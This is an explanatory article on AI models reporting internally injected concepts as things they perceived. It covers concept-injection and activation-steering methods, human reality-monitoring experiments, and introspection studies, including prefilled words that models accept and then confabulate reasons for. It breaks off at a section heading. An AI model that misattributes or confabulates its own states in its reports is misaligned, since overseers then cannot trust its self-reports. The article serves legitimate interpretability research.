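# When AI models report changes inside themselves as things they perceived

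## How a model can report something that was not in its input

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues showed one such model, Google DeepMind's Gemma-3-27B, a photograph of a zebra. While the model processed the photograph, the researchers added a pattern that stands for "pizza" to the model's internal numbers. The model described pizzas, even though the photograph had not changed.

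An answer of this kind is an observation report, a statement by a model about what its input or sensors contain. People who use VLMs normally take such statements as evidence about the picture. Here the pizzas came from a change inside the model, and the model presented them as part of the scene. Researchers disagree about what goes wrong in such a case, and the disagreement turns on how these models work inside. (Words such as "see", "perceive" and "thought" describe what a model reports. They imply nothing about experience.)

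### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

To turn text into numbers it can compute with, a language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Gemma 3's list has about 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The model then looks up a vector for each token, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow with a length and a direction. Training tends to give tokens with related meanings similar vectors, so a direction can come to represent a concept.

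The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 62 of them in Gemma-3-27B. Each layer performs multiplications, additions and similar operations using numbers called weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. The numbers the layers compute from a particular input are called activations, and they change with each photograph or question.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes how layers pass results to one another in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's own vector. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. For example, if the stream held only two numbers, (3, 1), and a layer computed (−1, 2), the next layer would receive (2, 3). In the 12-billion-parameter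 version of Gemma 3, the stream actually holds 3,840 numbers per position. What a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. One part of each layer, called attention, also copies information from one position to another, so the end of a sentence can depend on its beginning. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

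In the small example, the next layer receives only the sum, (2, 3), without the separate contributions that produced it. An experimenter who adds a vector to the stream is doing the same arithmetic as a layer, so later layers process the result as they would any other sum. They may still respond differently if the added vector's size or direction is unusual for that point in the text, but only experiments can show whether they do.

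### Images and movements as tokens

A VLM has to convert a picture into the same form as the text. Gemma 3 does this with a vision encoder, a separate network that takes the picture at 896 by 896 pixels, divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how averaging over neighbouring patches then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and how a learned multiplication converts the remaining 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses. These vectors, called image tokens, sit in the sequence beside the text tokens, and the same layers process both.

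For some concepts, a model's activations for a picture and for a word partly overlap. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, tested this in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They recorded the model's activation for a word such as "Jupiter" at a given layer, then generated an image by adjusting its pixels until the activations it caused pointed in a similar direction. A different model, GPT-5, then had to name what the image showed. Given a hint about the category, it recognised more than half of the animals in images built from first-layer activations. Without the hint, it recognised only animals reliably. The failed images don't rule out an overlap for other concepts, because the search for a matching image may have failed. Where the overlap exists, it is one reason why content from a word could be mistaken for content from a picture.

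A vision-language-action model (VLA) can also output movements. Its designers need a way to convert between discrete tokens and continuous movement. *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a common method, which splits the range of each dimension of movement, such as the gripper's forward position or its roll, into 256 bins and treats each bin as a token. The developers of OpenVLA, an open robot model, reassigned the 256 least-used tokens in its vocabulary to these bins, and the model predicts its next movement just as it predicts a next word. Other designs attach a separate module that produces the movement as real numbers. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives π0 as the reference case for this approach.

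Some VLAs also write down what they are about to do. Palnitkar and Kurdydyk (2026), in *Says Left, Reaches Right*, studied one such model, Galaxea G0.5. It takes in three camera images, a reading of the robot's state and an instruction. It then writes a plan, for example "Subtask: reach for the door handle with the right gripper", followed by a token that selects an arm and eight tokens that encode the motion. A decoder turns those into joint positions. The plan includes an observation report, that there is a door handle to reach for. A disturbance inside such a model could alter the sentence or the motion, and the output format doesn't guarantee that it alters both.

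### Building a concept vector and adding it

The pattern for "pizza" is a concept vector, and adding one to a model's activations is concept injection. It is a form of activation steering, the general practice of changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used concept injection to test what text models can report about their own states. To make a concept vector, he gives the model the prompt "Tell me about {word}" and records the activation at a chosen layer, at the last position before the answer begins, when the model has processed the request and is about to write about the word. He then subtracts the average activation for the same prompt with other words.

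The subtraction matters because most of what the activation contains has little to do with the word. Wybitul and colleagues describe each activation as a shared component plus a component specific to the word. The shared part would include, for instance, whatever reflects that a user has asked a question and an answer is due. Averaging over many unrelated words approximates the shared part, and taking it away leaves roughly what is distinctive about "pizza". Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues average over 50 such words and then scale the result to length one:

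v = (a(c) − m) / ‖a(c) − m‖

Here a(c) is the activation for concept c, m is the average over the unrelated words, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

The vector in the zebra case came from a visual version of this method. The researchers generated a picture of each of 150 concepts, showed it to the model with the question "What is in this image?", averaged the activations over the 256 image tokens and subtracted the average over all the concepts. For pizza, the resulting vector captures how a picture of one changes the activations at the image tokens, while the text version captures how a request to talk about pizza changes them at the point where an answer starts. The two vectors for the same concept are only partly aligned, so it matters which one an experiment uses.

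Researchers can test the hypothesis that such a direction stands for a concept by changing a model's activations along it. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) built vectors for colours from artificial images of single coloured shapes. They then gave a version of Qwen a photograph of a red rose, measured how far its activations pointed along "red", and replaced that amount with an equal amount along "blue". The model described the rose as blue, in fluent text that stayed on topic. The direction learned from artificial images also worked on a photograph, which is hard to explain if it encoded only some quirk of those images.

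To inject a concept, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues replace the residual stream h at the chosen positions as follows:

h → h + α‖h‖v

The number α sets the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream's length. At layer 37 of Gemma-3-27B, the stream at the answer positions has an average length of about 51,600, so with α = 0.2 the added vector has a length of about 10,300. If the concept vector is at right angles to the stream, the sum is only 2% longer than the original stream and points about 11 degrees away from it.

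Before scaling, the text-derived concept vectors at this layer have an average length of about 4,060, which is how far a prompt about a particular word shifts the activation, on average, from that of the average prompt. The injection is about two and a half times as large, so it pushes the model towards the concept considerably more strongly than an ordinary request to discuss it would.

Setting the strength relative to the stream also makes layers easier to compare. The unscaled concept vectors are about twenty times longer at layer 41 than at layer 21, while the stream is about three times longer. Their length is less than 2% of the stream's at layer 21 and about 11% at layer 41. The formula removes this difference, but equal strengths may still have different effects on what the model writes at different layers.

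### Where a disturbance can enter

A model can misdescribe a picture because the pixels were altered. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, showed that changes too small for a person to notice can lead a VLM to describe a tank as an ambulance. *When Surfaces Lie* (2026) reports captions of altered images that mention objects nobody would find there, such as a guitar in a bus scene. These descriptions are false, but the model is right that their content came from the image. Anyone who has the original file can find the alteration by comparing it with the altered one.

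A disturbance can also enter the image pathway inside the model, either in the vision encoder or at the image tokens as they pass through the language model. In the zebra case, the researchers added the pizza vector at the image tokens in layer 21. The photograph was unchanged, but the language model has no access to it. The model's only evidence about the picture is the activations at the image tokens and whatever attention has copied from them. Arguably, "there are pizzas" is the natural reading of that evidence, and the model has little basis for any other answer.

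That defence is weaker in the version of the experiment where the researchers inject the concept as the model writes its answer, at the few tokens that open its turn (four in Gemma-3-27B) and at every token it then generates. The model processes the picture and the question before the injection begins, so the concept is absent from every input position. Models sometimes still report the concept as visible, although a model that tracked where the concept was located would have grounds not to.

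### Two opposite errors

Source monitoring, a term from human psychology, means working out where a piece of information came from. Source misattribution means reporting content under the wrong source. In the zebra case, the model reports internal content as something it perceived. This can also happen without an image. When Lindsey injected the concept "dust" too strongly into a Claude model during a text-only conversation, the model wrote of a "faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as though it had a surface in front of it.

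A model can also make the opposite error and report something it perceived as an inner thought. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues told Gemma-3-27B that they sometimes insert concepts into its activations, then showed it a picture of a dog and inserted nothing. With one wording of the prompt, the model reported "loyalty" as an inserted thought for the dog and "temptation" for an apple. This only partly mirrors the pizza case, because loyalty is not visible in a photograph of a dog. The picture prompted an association, which the model attributed to tampering that never took place.

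The first error leads anyone who trusts the report to believe in an object that does not exist, while the second may lead them to discount a response that the scene itself produced. Correcting one error can also make the other more common. For example, training a model to say "that was only a thought" more readily could reduce false sightings but increase false reports of tampering.

### Why researchers insert the concept themselves

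The cause of an ordinary false description is hard to trace. If a VLM mentions a fork beside a plate when the image shows no fork, the cause might be a blurred patch of the image, a learned association between plates and forks, or something else. Asking the model does not reliably reveal the cause. Lindsey points out that one cannot distinguish a genuine report of an internal state from an invented one through conversation alone, because models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives and can imitate such descriptions without drawing on any internal state of their own.

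Injection avoids this problem because the experimenter knows the true source. The experimenter chooses the concept, layer, positions and strength, and can run the same photograph again with nothing added. The experimenter can then check separately whether an answer names the right concept and whether it assigns that concept to the right source.

The drawback of injection is that it is artificial. Lindsey notes that it puts models in a setting unlike anything in their training or use, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say that their rates describe responses to controlled changes in activations, not behaviour under natural conditions. A model might handle its own stray associations better or worse than it handles an injected vector.

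Even though the source of the inserted concept is known, the zebra result does not show what failed, if anything, when a model describes the concept as something it saw. The model may have misjudged the source, if it infers where its content came from using cues and those cues were misleading. In that case, changing the cues while keeping the concept fixed should change the report from "seen" to "thought". Alternatively, the process that writes the report may have access to only some of the model's internal states. Then certain injections should go unreported however helpful the cues are. Or perhaps nothing failed, because no part of the model keeps track of sources and "pizza" just became the most likely word to write. If so, the wording of the question and the injected vector's usual effect on the next word should be enough to explain the answers.

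## The view that models infer the source and sometimes infer it wrongly

One view of the zebra case is that the activations don't record where "pizza" came from, so the model has to infer the source from cues such as the concept's strength or the positions it occupies. The inference is usually right, because in ordinary use most content that looks like part of a picture does come from one. It is wrong when internal content happens to have the properties of something perceived.

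The best argument for this view comes from research on people. *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) considers someone who imagines turning a couch to see whether it will fit through a door. The imagined couch has to behave as a real one would, so the brain needs what it has learned about objects from seeing them. Keeping a second copy of that knowledge only for imagination would prevent confusion between the imagined and the seen, but it would take a great deal of neural tissue. Copying only the image of the couch would not help, because an image doesn't show what would happen as the couch turns. The brain seems to reuse its perceptual systems instead, and brain imaging and recordings from single cells support this. Activity in those systems can therefore come from the eyes or from imagination, and the brain has to tell which.

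A vision-language model has a similar problem because the same layers process pictures and the model's own words and pass on only a running sum. This suggests that a model that reports sources correctly needs some way of inferring them, though it doesn't prove that any part of a model does so.

### The cues that people use

The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye set out the theory for human memory in *Reality Monitoring* (1981). Suppose someone remembers locking the front door but isn't sure whether they did it or only meant to. In Johnson and Raye's model, the person judges by the qualities of the memory. Schooler and colleagues (1986) explain in *Qualities of the Unreal* that, according to the model, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and more information about place and time, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental work that produced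 them. The person probably locked the door if they recall the cold key and the neighbour walking past, but may not have if they mainly recall telling themselves to do it.

Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, offered a framework for sources of every kind. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of deciding whether a story came from a tabloid or a news magazine. According to *The role of executive function in children's source monitoring*, the cues in this framework include the meaning of the remembered content and the emotion that went with it. People also use prior knowledge and expectations, so someone who recalls a report of an alien invasion will probably decide that it came from the tabloid, even without any memory of the page.

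Because people rely on such cues, the theory predicts that they will more easily mistake an imagined object for a real one if it shares features with something they saw. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin (1998) found that subjects more often claimed to have seen an imagined object when it looked like, or was related in meaning to, an object they had seen. The error rate rose with the number of seen objects that the imagined one resembled.

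Thoughts that come easily should also be easy to mistake for perceptions, because they leave few traces of mental work. This is a standard explanation of why people who study a list of related words often "remember" a related word that was never on it. Errors also tend to go in one direction. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) found that healthy people mistook their own thoughts or speech for something external more often than the reverse.

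### Real pictures that people took for imagination

The best-known experiment on such confusions produced the opposite error, in which people take something they see for something they imagine. Mary Cheves West Perky ran it at Cornell University and published it in 1910, and Burnett (2024) reconstructs it in *The Eye and the Mind*. Her subjects faced a pane of frosted glass that looked like part of the wall. An experimenter asked them to look at a white dot on the glass and imagine a tomato. Once a subject reported having an image in mind, two assistants in a hidden room behind the wall slowly brightened a lamp behind red filters and a tomato-shaped cutout, and a faint red tomato appeared on the glass. They then did the same with a book, a banana, an orange, a leaf and a lemon, each in a suitable colour.

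Perky tested three children, then more than two dozen undergraduates and a group of graduate students in psychology. On a few trials a noise or a glint of light revealed the projection. Otherwise every subject took it for imagination, although onlookers who were not imagining anything could see it. The projection still affected what the subjects described, so its content reached them even though they misjudged its source. One noticed that the banana was upright, although they had first pictured it lying flat. Another was trying to imagine a maple leaf and was surprised to get an elm leaf.

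According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Perky Experiment*, the psychologist Sydney Segal at first failed to repeat Perky's result because her subjects noticed the projections. She succeeded only after getting them to relax. Segal concluded that forming a mental image interferes with seeing, so a picture has to be brighter before a person detects it. If she was right, Perky's subjects never properly saw the projected tomato, so they did not misjudge its source.

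The upright banana is hard to explain on this reading, and so is one of Segal's own results. She asked relaxed subjects to imagine the New York skyline while she projected a faint tomato, and several described New York at sunset. A picture might influence what a person imagines without the person consciously seeing the picture, so neither case is conclusive. Burnett judges that interference explains only part of the effect.

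### Signal strength and the judgement of reality

Experiments of this kind are hard to repeat on the same person because anyone who learns that real pictures may appear will start to look for them. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) therefore gave each participant a single critical trial and recruited hundreds of participants online.

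Participants watched flickering visual noise and imagined tilted stripes in it. After each of ten trials, they rated how vivid their image was, from 1 to 5. On the tenth trial, without warning, real stripes gradually appeared in the noise until they were just about visible. The real stripes had the imagined tilt for some participants and were perpendicular to it for others. After the usual rating, the researchers asked participants whether real stripes had been on the screen.

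Dijkstra and Fleming compared three hypotheses. X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, V is the strength of the imagined signal, and w is a weight on X. Each hypothesis gives a formula for P, the strength the person uses to judge whether the stripes are real. The person answers "real" if P exceeds a threshold.

| Hypothesis | P | Effect of imagining the same tilt as the real stripes |
|---|---|---|
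| The two signals stay separate | X | None |
| Imagery suppresses matching input, as Perky's result suggests | wX − V | Fewer "real" answers |
| The two signals mix | V + wX | More "real" answers |

In the third case, suppose the threshold is 2.5, the imagined signal has strength 2 and the real stripes add 1. If the tilts match, the total is 3 and the person answers "real". If they don't, the signal for the imagined tilt stays at 2, below the threshold.

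The results fitted the third hypothesis. Among the 272 participants in the final analysis, 41% judged the stripes real when the tilts matched and 25% when they did not. In the matching group, those who answered "real" had rated their imagery as more vivid on average (3.12) than the rest had (2.16).

Dijkstra and Fleming ran a second experiment, in which no stripes ever appeared, to rule out the possibility that these people had rated the real stripes instead of their own image. They recruited until 40 usable participants had reported stripes that were not there, which took a final sample of 339. Those who made the error had rated their imagery's vividness at 2.8 on average, against 2.29 for those who answered correctly. This is the human result closest to the pizza case, because an internal image led people to report something on the screen, and did so more often when it was vivid.

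Participants in the second experiment who wrongly reported stripes had given higher vividness ratings on the earlier trials. But in the first experiment, when the tilts matched, participants who dismissed real stripes as imaginary had also given higher earlier ratings. If everyone used the same threshold, people with more vivid imagery should have answered "real" more often. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to find a threshold that cleanly separates imagined signals from perceived ones.

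The threshold may also explain why Perky's subjects erred in the other direction. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that people set the threshold according to what they expect. Hardly anyone in 1910 would have expected a hidden projector, so the subjects could have mistaken even a fairly strong signal for imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming also allow that Perky's result may have been a fluke of a small sample.

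The theory predicts that AI models will more often mistake internal content for something they perceived when that content is stronger. Researchers can test this directly by varying the strength α in concept injection. A stronger injection may also make the model name the concept more often under any description, so researchers need to measure how often the model says it saw the concept as a proportion of the answers that name it.

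Strength is probably not the only cue. Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea also discuss control, since people can usually change what they imagine at will. Neither cue is decisive. Some images come to mind involuntarily, and people can control perception to some extent by directing their attention. The review *Imagery* (2026) adds that people can vividly imagine impossible objects without taking them for real.

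### Six language models and a list of word pairs

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, July 2026) adapts a human memory test for text models. In half of the trials, the model receives a pair of words and repeats the second. In the other half, the second word is blank and the model has to invent one. The model then labels the second word "external" (supplied in the task) or "internal" (its own) and rates its confidence from 1 to 6. The word lists come from research on false memories, so the supplied words are ones the model might well have produced itself.

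The researchers tested four versions of Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters and with or without extra training to run at lower numerical precision. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 4, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Ranjan and colleagues varied how far the source question was from the word:

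- In the single-turn arrangement, the model did everything in one reply.
- In the trial chain, it repeated or invented the word in one turn and judged the source two turns later, after rating how related the two words were.
- In the episodic chain, it first worked through a whole block of 10 or 20 pairs. A separate test then showed only the first word of each pair and asked where the second had come from.

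In the first two arrangements, every model always identified its own words correctly. Accuracy on supplied words varied. Llama 3.3 got 94% right in a single turn and 100% in the trial chain, while the smallest Gemma got 48% right in the trial chain.

Some of these errors began before the source question. A model might receive "bed" and "pillow" and write "bed" and "sleep". Ranjan and colleagues call this a reading hallucination, a failure to reproduce the supplied word. If the model then calls "sleep" its own word, the answer is scored as wrong, although in a sense it is right. Such failures were the strongest predictor of source errors in the first two arrangements. Without them, the predicted accuracy for supplied words was at least 91% for every model with a reliable estimate. The smallest Gemma was a partial exception. In the trial chain, it copied the word correctly far more often than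 in a single turn, but it judged the source of correctly copied words accurately only 54% of the time.

In the delayed test the pattern reversed. On average across all conditions, the models correctly attributed 66% of supplied words and 48% of self-generated ones. In half the runs, each new message began with feedback on the model's previous answer. Without this feedback, the figures were 76% and 38%, while with it both were about 57%.

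Reading hallucinations do not explain these delayed errors. Without feedback, the models still misjudged the source of about a fifth of the supplied words they had copied correctly (79% correct, compared with 68% for miscopied words). With feedback, they were slightly less accurate on correctly copied words than on miscopied ones (53% compared with 59%). A reading hallucination also requires a word to read, so it cannot directly cause the more common errors, which were about words the models had invented.

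Ranjan and colleagues think the reversal supports Johnson and Raye. In their view, supplied words carry richer perceptual and contextual features, which help once the model can no longer rely on having just written a word. Like people, the models also tended to attribute what they had produced to an outside source.

### Misjudged sources and habitual answers

A model could produce the same averages without inferring the source of any word. Suppose it answers "external" at random 70% of the time. It will be correct for about 70% of the supplied words and 30% of its own. Its answers don't depend on the words, but the result looks like a tendency to mistake its own words for the user's.

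Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of self-generated words that the model labels internal, and F is the share of supplied words it labels internal. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The random model above labels 30% of each kind internal, so H and F are equal and d′ is zero. A model that favors neither answer and is right 84% of the time has a d′ of about 2.

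Without feedback, most of the six models had a d′ close to zero in the delayed test. In an extreme case, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma with the extra training called all its own words external in 376 of its 400 runs without feedback. Llama 3.3 was the clear exception, with a d′ of 2.0 after the shorter list and 1.6 after the longer one.

A preference for one answer is compatible with the human theory. People who cannot remember a source guess from what they know and expect, as *Does context recollection depend on the base-rate of contextual features?* explains. A change in Dijkstra and Fleming's threshold also makes one answer more common. But the theory requires the answer to depend at least partly on the qualities of the item, and most of these models showed little sign of that. The overall gap between 76% and 38% is therefore weak evidence that the models misjudged sources, and the result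 for Llama 3.3 is better evidence that a language model can tell sources apart at all.

Feedback changed the answers in ways that a fixed habit would not explain. Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.3 on the shorter list. The smallest Gemma fell to −0.95, meaning it tended to give the wrong answer for both kinds of word. Its answers could not have been wrong so consistently unless they depended on the source in some way, perhaps because it misapplied the corrections.

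Asking the models how sure they were would not have exposed the errors. In the delayed test, confidence was almost unrelated to whether an answer was correct, and for Llama 3.3 with feedback on the shorter list, it tended to be higher when the model was wrong. People's confidence seems similarly unhelpful for detecting the kind of error found in the stripes experiments, judging by *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024).

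### A model can reread the conversation

The comparison with human memory has a larger weakness. A person taking a delayed test has only their memory of the list, but in the episodic chain the whole list stays in the conversation, and the model can copy information from any earlier position through attention. For each test word, an earlier message shows either a second word or a blank, so the model could answer perfectly by finding that message, without considering how detailed or effortful anything was.

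This makes both good and bad scores harder to interpret. Llama 3.3 may have done well because it looked up the blanks, in which case its score doesn't show whether it can infer a source from subtler cues. The other models may have done badly because they failed to find the right message, whereas a person would fail because a memory had faded. Some models may not have had the full list. Ranjan and colleagues left the maximum conversation length at the default settings of Ollama, the program that ran the models, and a model could have lost the earliest part of any conversation that exceeded that limit.

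"Internal" also means something different in this experiment than in the zebra case. The self-generated words are text that the model wrote and can read in the conversation, whereas an injected concept is a change in activations that no message records. Psychology has a similar distinction. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* uses "reality testing" for separating real from imagined things during perception, as in Perky's experiment, and "reality monitoring" for doing so in memory. The word-pair task resembles reality monitoring, while the pizza report is closer to reality testing.

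Injection therefore tests the view more strictly than the word pairs do. If a model reports a photographed pizza as something it saw and an injected pizza concept as a thought, and does so more often than a bias toward one answer would produce, it must be using some difference in the activations. That difference might be the concept's strength, its position, or whether it resembles the activations produced by a picture or by a word.

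## The view that models have limited access to their own states

A second view is that language models can sometimes detect what their activations contain and report it as an internal state, but that this ability covers only some states and often fails. On this view, a model that describes an injected concept of pizza as part of a photograph has detected the concept but not that it was internal. It might have detected both if the concept, the injection strength or the question had been different.

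The main evidence comes from experiments on Claude models that Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, published in October 2025. He counts a self-report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- That influence runs inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can reread.
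- It draws on a representation of the state as a state, such as "a thought about love", and not merely on an impulse to say "love".

The last condition is hard to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" because such answers usually begin that way, and continue with "love" because the push has made that the most likely next word. Lindsey therefore asks whether the model detects an injected thought. A "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely, but it has no obvious connection with answering "yes". To say yes, the model needs what Lindsey, speaking to VentureBeat, called "one step of meta". He treats success as indirect evidence for the fourth condition, not as a demonstration of it.

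### Detecting and naming a concept

In the first experiment, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Lindsey built vectors for 50 words, including "dust", "bread" and "secrecy", and added one of them to the activations from just before the question until the end of the answer.

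A second model graded the answers. An answer succeeded only if it was coherent and the model first reported noticing an injected thought, then named the right concept. The order matters because a model can learn about an injection by reading its own output. In one trial, the model denied any injection, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said that it detected a thought.

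Lindsey's published grading instructions also reject answers of the form "Yes, I detect a [concept word]", because this wording suggests that the model detected a physical object. A model that took the concept for something it perceived would therefore fail the test. The score does not separate those detection answers from plain denials, so it can't show how common those detection answers were.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, none of Anthropic's released models in the study gave a false alarm, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The 20% is probably a slight overestimate, because it is the best result from many combinations of layer and strength, each tested in 50 trials. However, these were the most capable of the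 nine released models that Lindsey tested in 2025, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since.

Lindsey tested whether injection makes a model more likely to say yes to any question. He injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and "yes" answers did not become more frequent. He also tested whether a model might claim a detection just to be able to talk about the concept, using a prompt that let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported detections in 18% of 50 trials.

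A model seems able to notice an injection without knowing what it was about. Random vectors had to be as long as a concept vector at four times the usual strength to be noticed, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100. The model noticed concept vectors with their direction reversed about as often as ordinary ones, but the words it then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern. Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying what it was.

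### The calm ocean and the speck of dust

Most trials fail, and two of the failures resemble the zebra case. When Lindsey injected "ocean", the model once answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The second sentence might describe a scene, or it might be a metaphor for an untroubled mind. Either way, the concept influenced the model's choice of words even though the model denied detecting it. Lindsey calls this a clear failure of introspective awareness, or at least a failure to show it, since a trained tendency to refuse could have hidden a detection.

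In the other failure, a Claude model in a text-only conversation described a speck of dust as if it were present. The concept had been injected at high strength, and Lindsey lists the answer among "unrealistic claims about its sensory inputs". At strength 2, Opus 4.1 correctly reported the same concept as an injected thought, describing a sense of dust "that feels artificially prominent in my processing".

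Lindsey tried injection strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. These multiply the concept vector itself, so they are not on the same scale as the α of the zebra experiment. When the injection was weak, the model typically denied detecting an injected concept, and strengths of 2 and 4 produced the most successes. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the answer. Besides claiming to sense things, the model could lose track of what it was ("fruits and vegetables are good for me"), ignore the question or produce garbled text.

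The two dust answers fit the prediction, drawn from Dijkstra and Fleming's work, that models will more often mistake internal content for something perceived when that content is strong. They also fit the more mundane explanation that a very strong injection disrupts the model generally and the speck is one of several symptoms. Two answers are too few to tell which is right.

Models may also fall between the two descriptions. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining that he could inject concepts. Injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. In one, where the concept was "amphitheaters", the model wrote of "a persistent sensory quality like architectural spaces layered within my processing". That answer places the concept inside the model but describes it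 in perceptual terms.

### An injected concept and a sentence at the same positions

Lindsey makes his concept vectors from a model's responses to text, so injecting one might make the model hallucinate text about the concept. He tested this in his second experiment by giving the model a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and injecting an unrelated concept, such as "bread", at the sentence's tokens. In one version of the prompt, he asked the model which word it thought about as it read the line, and in the other he asked it to repeat the line.

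For the first question, a judge model decided which of ten words the answer was closest to, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. For the second, the model being tested had to reproduce the sentence exactly. Lindsey counted a sentence-concept pair as a success only if the model got both right. At intermediate strengths, Opus 4.1 could name the concept and still copy the sentence exactly. All the models did well above chance over 50 pairs, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

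This shows that an injection need not overwrite the input. It is weaker evidence about whether the model knows which content came from where, because neither prompt includes that question. One prompt requests the concept and the other requests the text, and Lindsey suggests that each may use different attention heads (the separate units that make up attention). The sentence also stays intact in the layers before the injection, where some heads could copy it regardless of what happens later. Lindsey noticed informally that the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately", and he presents the experiment as proof that the ability exists, not that it is general.

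### Words that someone else put in the model's mouth

The third experiment concerns the opposite error, in which a model mistakes outside content for its own. Some systems let users write the beginning of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind as it read a sentence, prefilled a random word as its reply, and then asked whether it had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically said it was an accident.

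A model could reach that verdict from the conversation alone, since "bread" has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To test whether the models also used their earlier activations, Lindsey injected the vector for the prefilled word at the tokens of the sentence, before the word appeared. The models then more often accepted the word as intended, with the largest shift in Opus 4 and 4.1. Injecting an unrelated word's vector had a smaller effect, if any. Injecting the same vector after the reply had no similar effect, so the concept had to be present before the word.

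The models therefore seem to use earlier activations to judge whether a word was their own, which is a kind of access. But the injection made them judge wrongly, and they then invented reasons for having thought of the word. Someone who thinks models infer sources from cues would expect this result, because a matching internal state is normally a good sign that the model chose the word, but here it was a false one.

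In Opus 4.1, this effect was strongest for injections slightly over halfway through the model. Injecting at the layer that had worked best in the other two experiments had no effect. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms for answering different questions about themselves, and finds no evidence of a general one.

### Detection signals that do not reach the answer

Lindsey's 20% counts only what the models wrote. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked for detections that don't appear in a model's answer. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and injected a vector for one of nine concepts into layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the prewritten first exchange of a conversation. They then removed the vector and asked the model about it.

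Nothing disturbed the model while it processed the question, and it had written nothing under the concept's influence, but it could still pick up traces of the concept from the first exchange through attention. The researchers supplied "The answer is" and measured the probability that "yes" would come next.

With a plain, accurate description of the injection, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how information from earlier tokens can reach later ones and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. In a companion post, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, the researchers argue that even a tiny shift counts if it depends on the injection, because something in the model must then be responding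 to the injection.

They also used a method called the logit lens, which takes the step that converts the final vector into word scores and applies it to vectors from earlier layers. The signal for "yes" appeared at about layer 48 and was strongest at layers 58 to 62, where in the best conditions it approached 100%. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers, so the model could carry a strong signal of the injection and still answer no.

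Injection barely changed the model's answers to clear-cut factual questions, which rules out a general push towards "yes". Answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about injection. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model becoming less certain.

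In a separate test, the researchers gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. With the best prompt, and with the answer read from layer 62, the model correctly identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". This is roughly what we would expect if the model had limited access to its own states and could report some concepts but not others. The vectors for "cats" and "bread" may also have left weaker traces.

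### What happens inside Gemma

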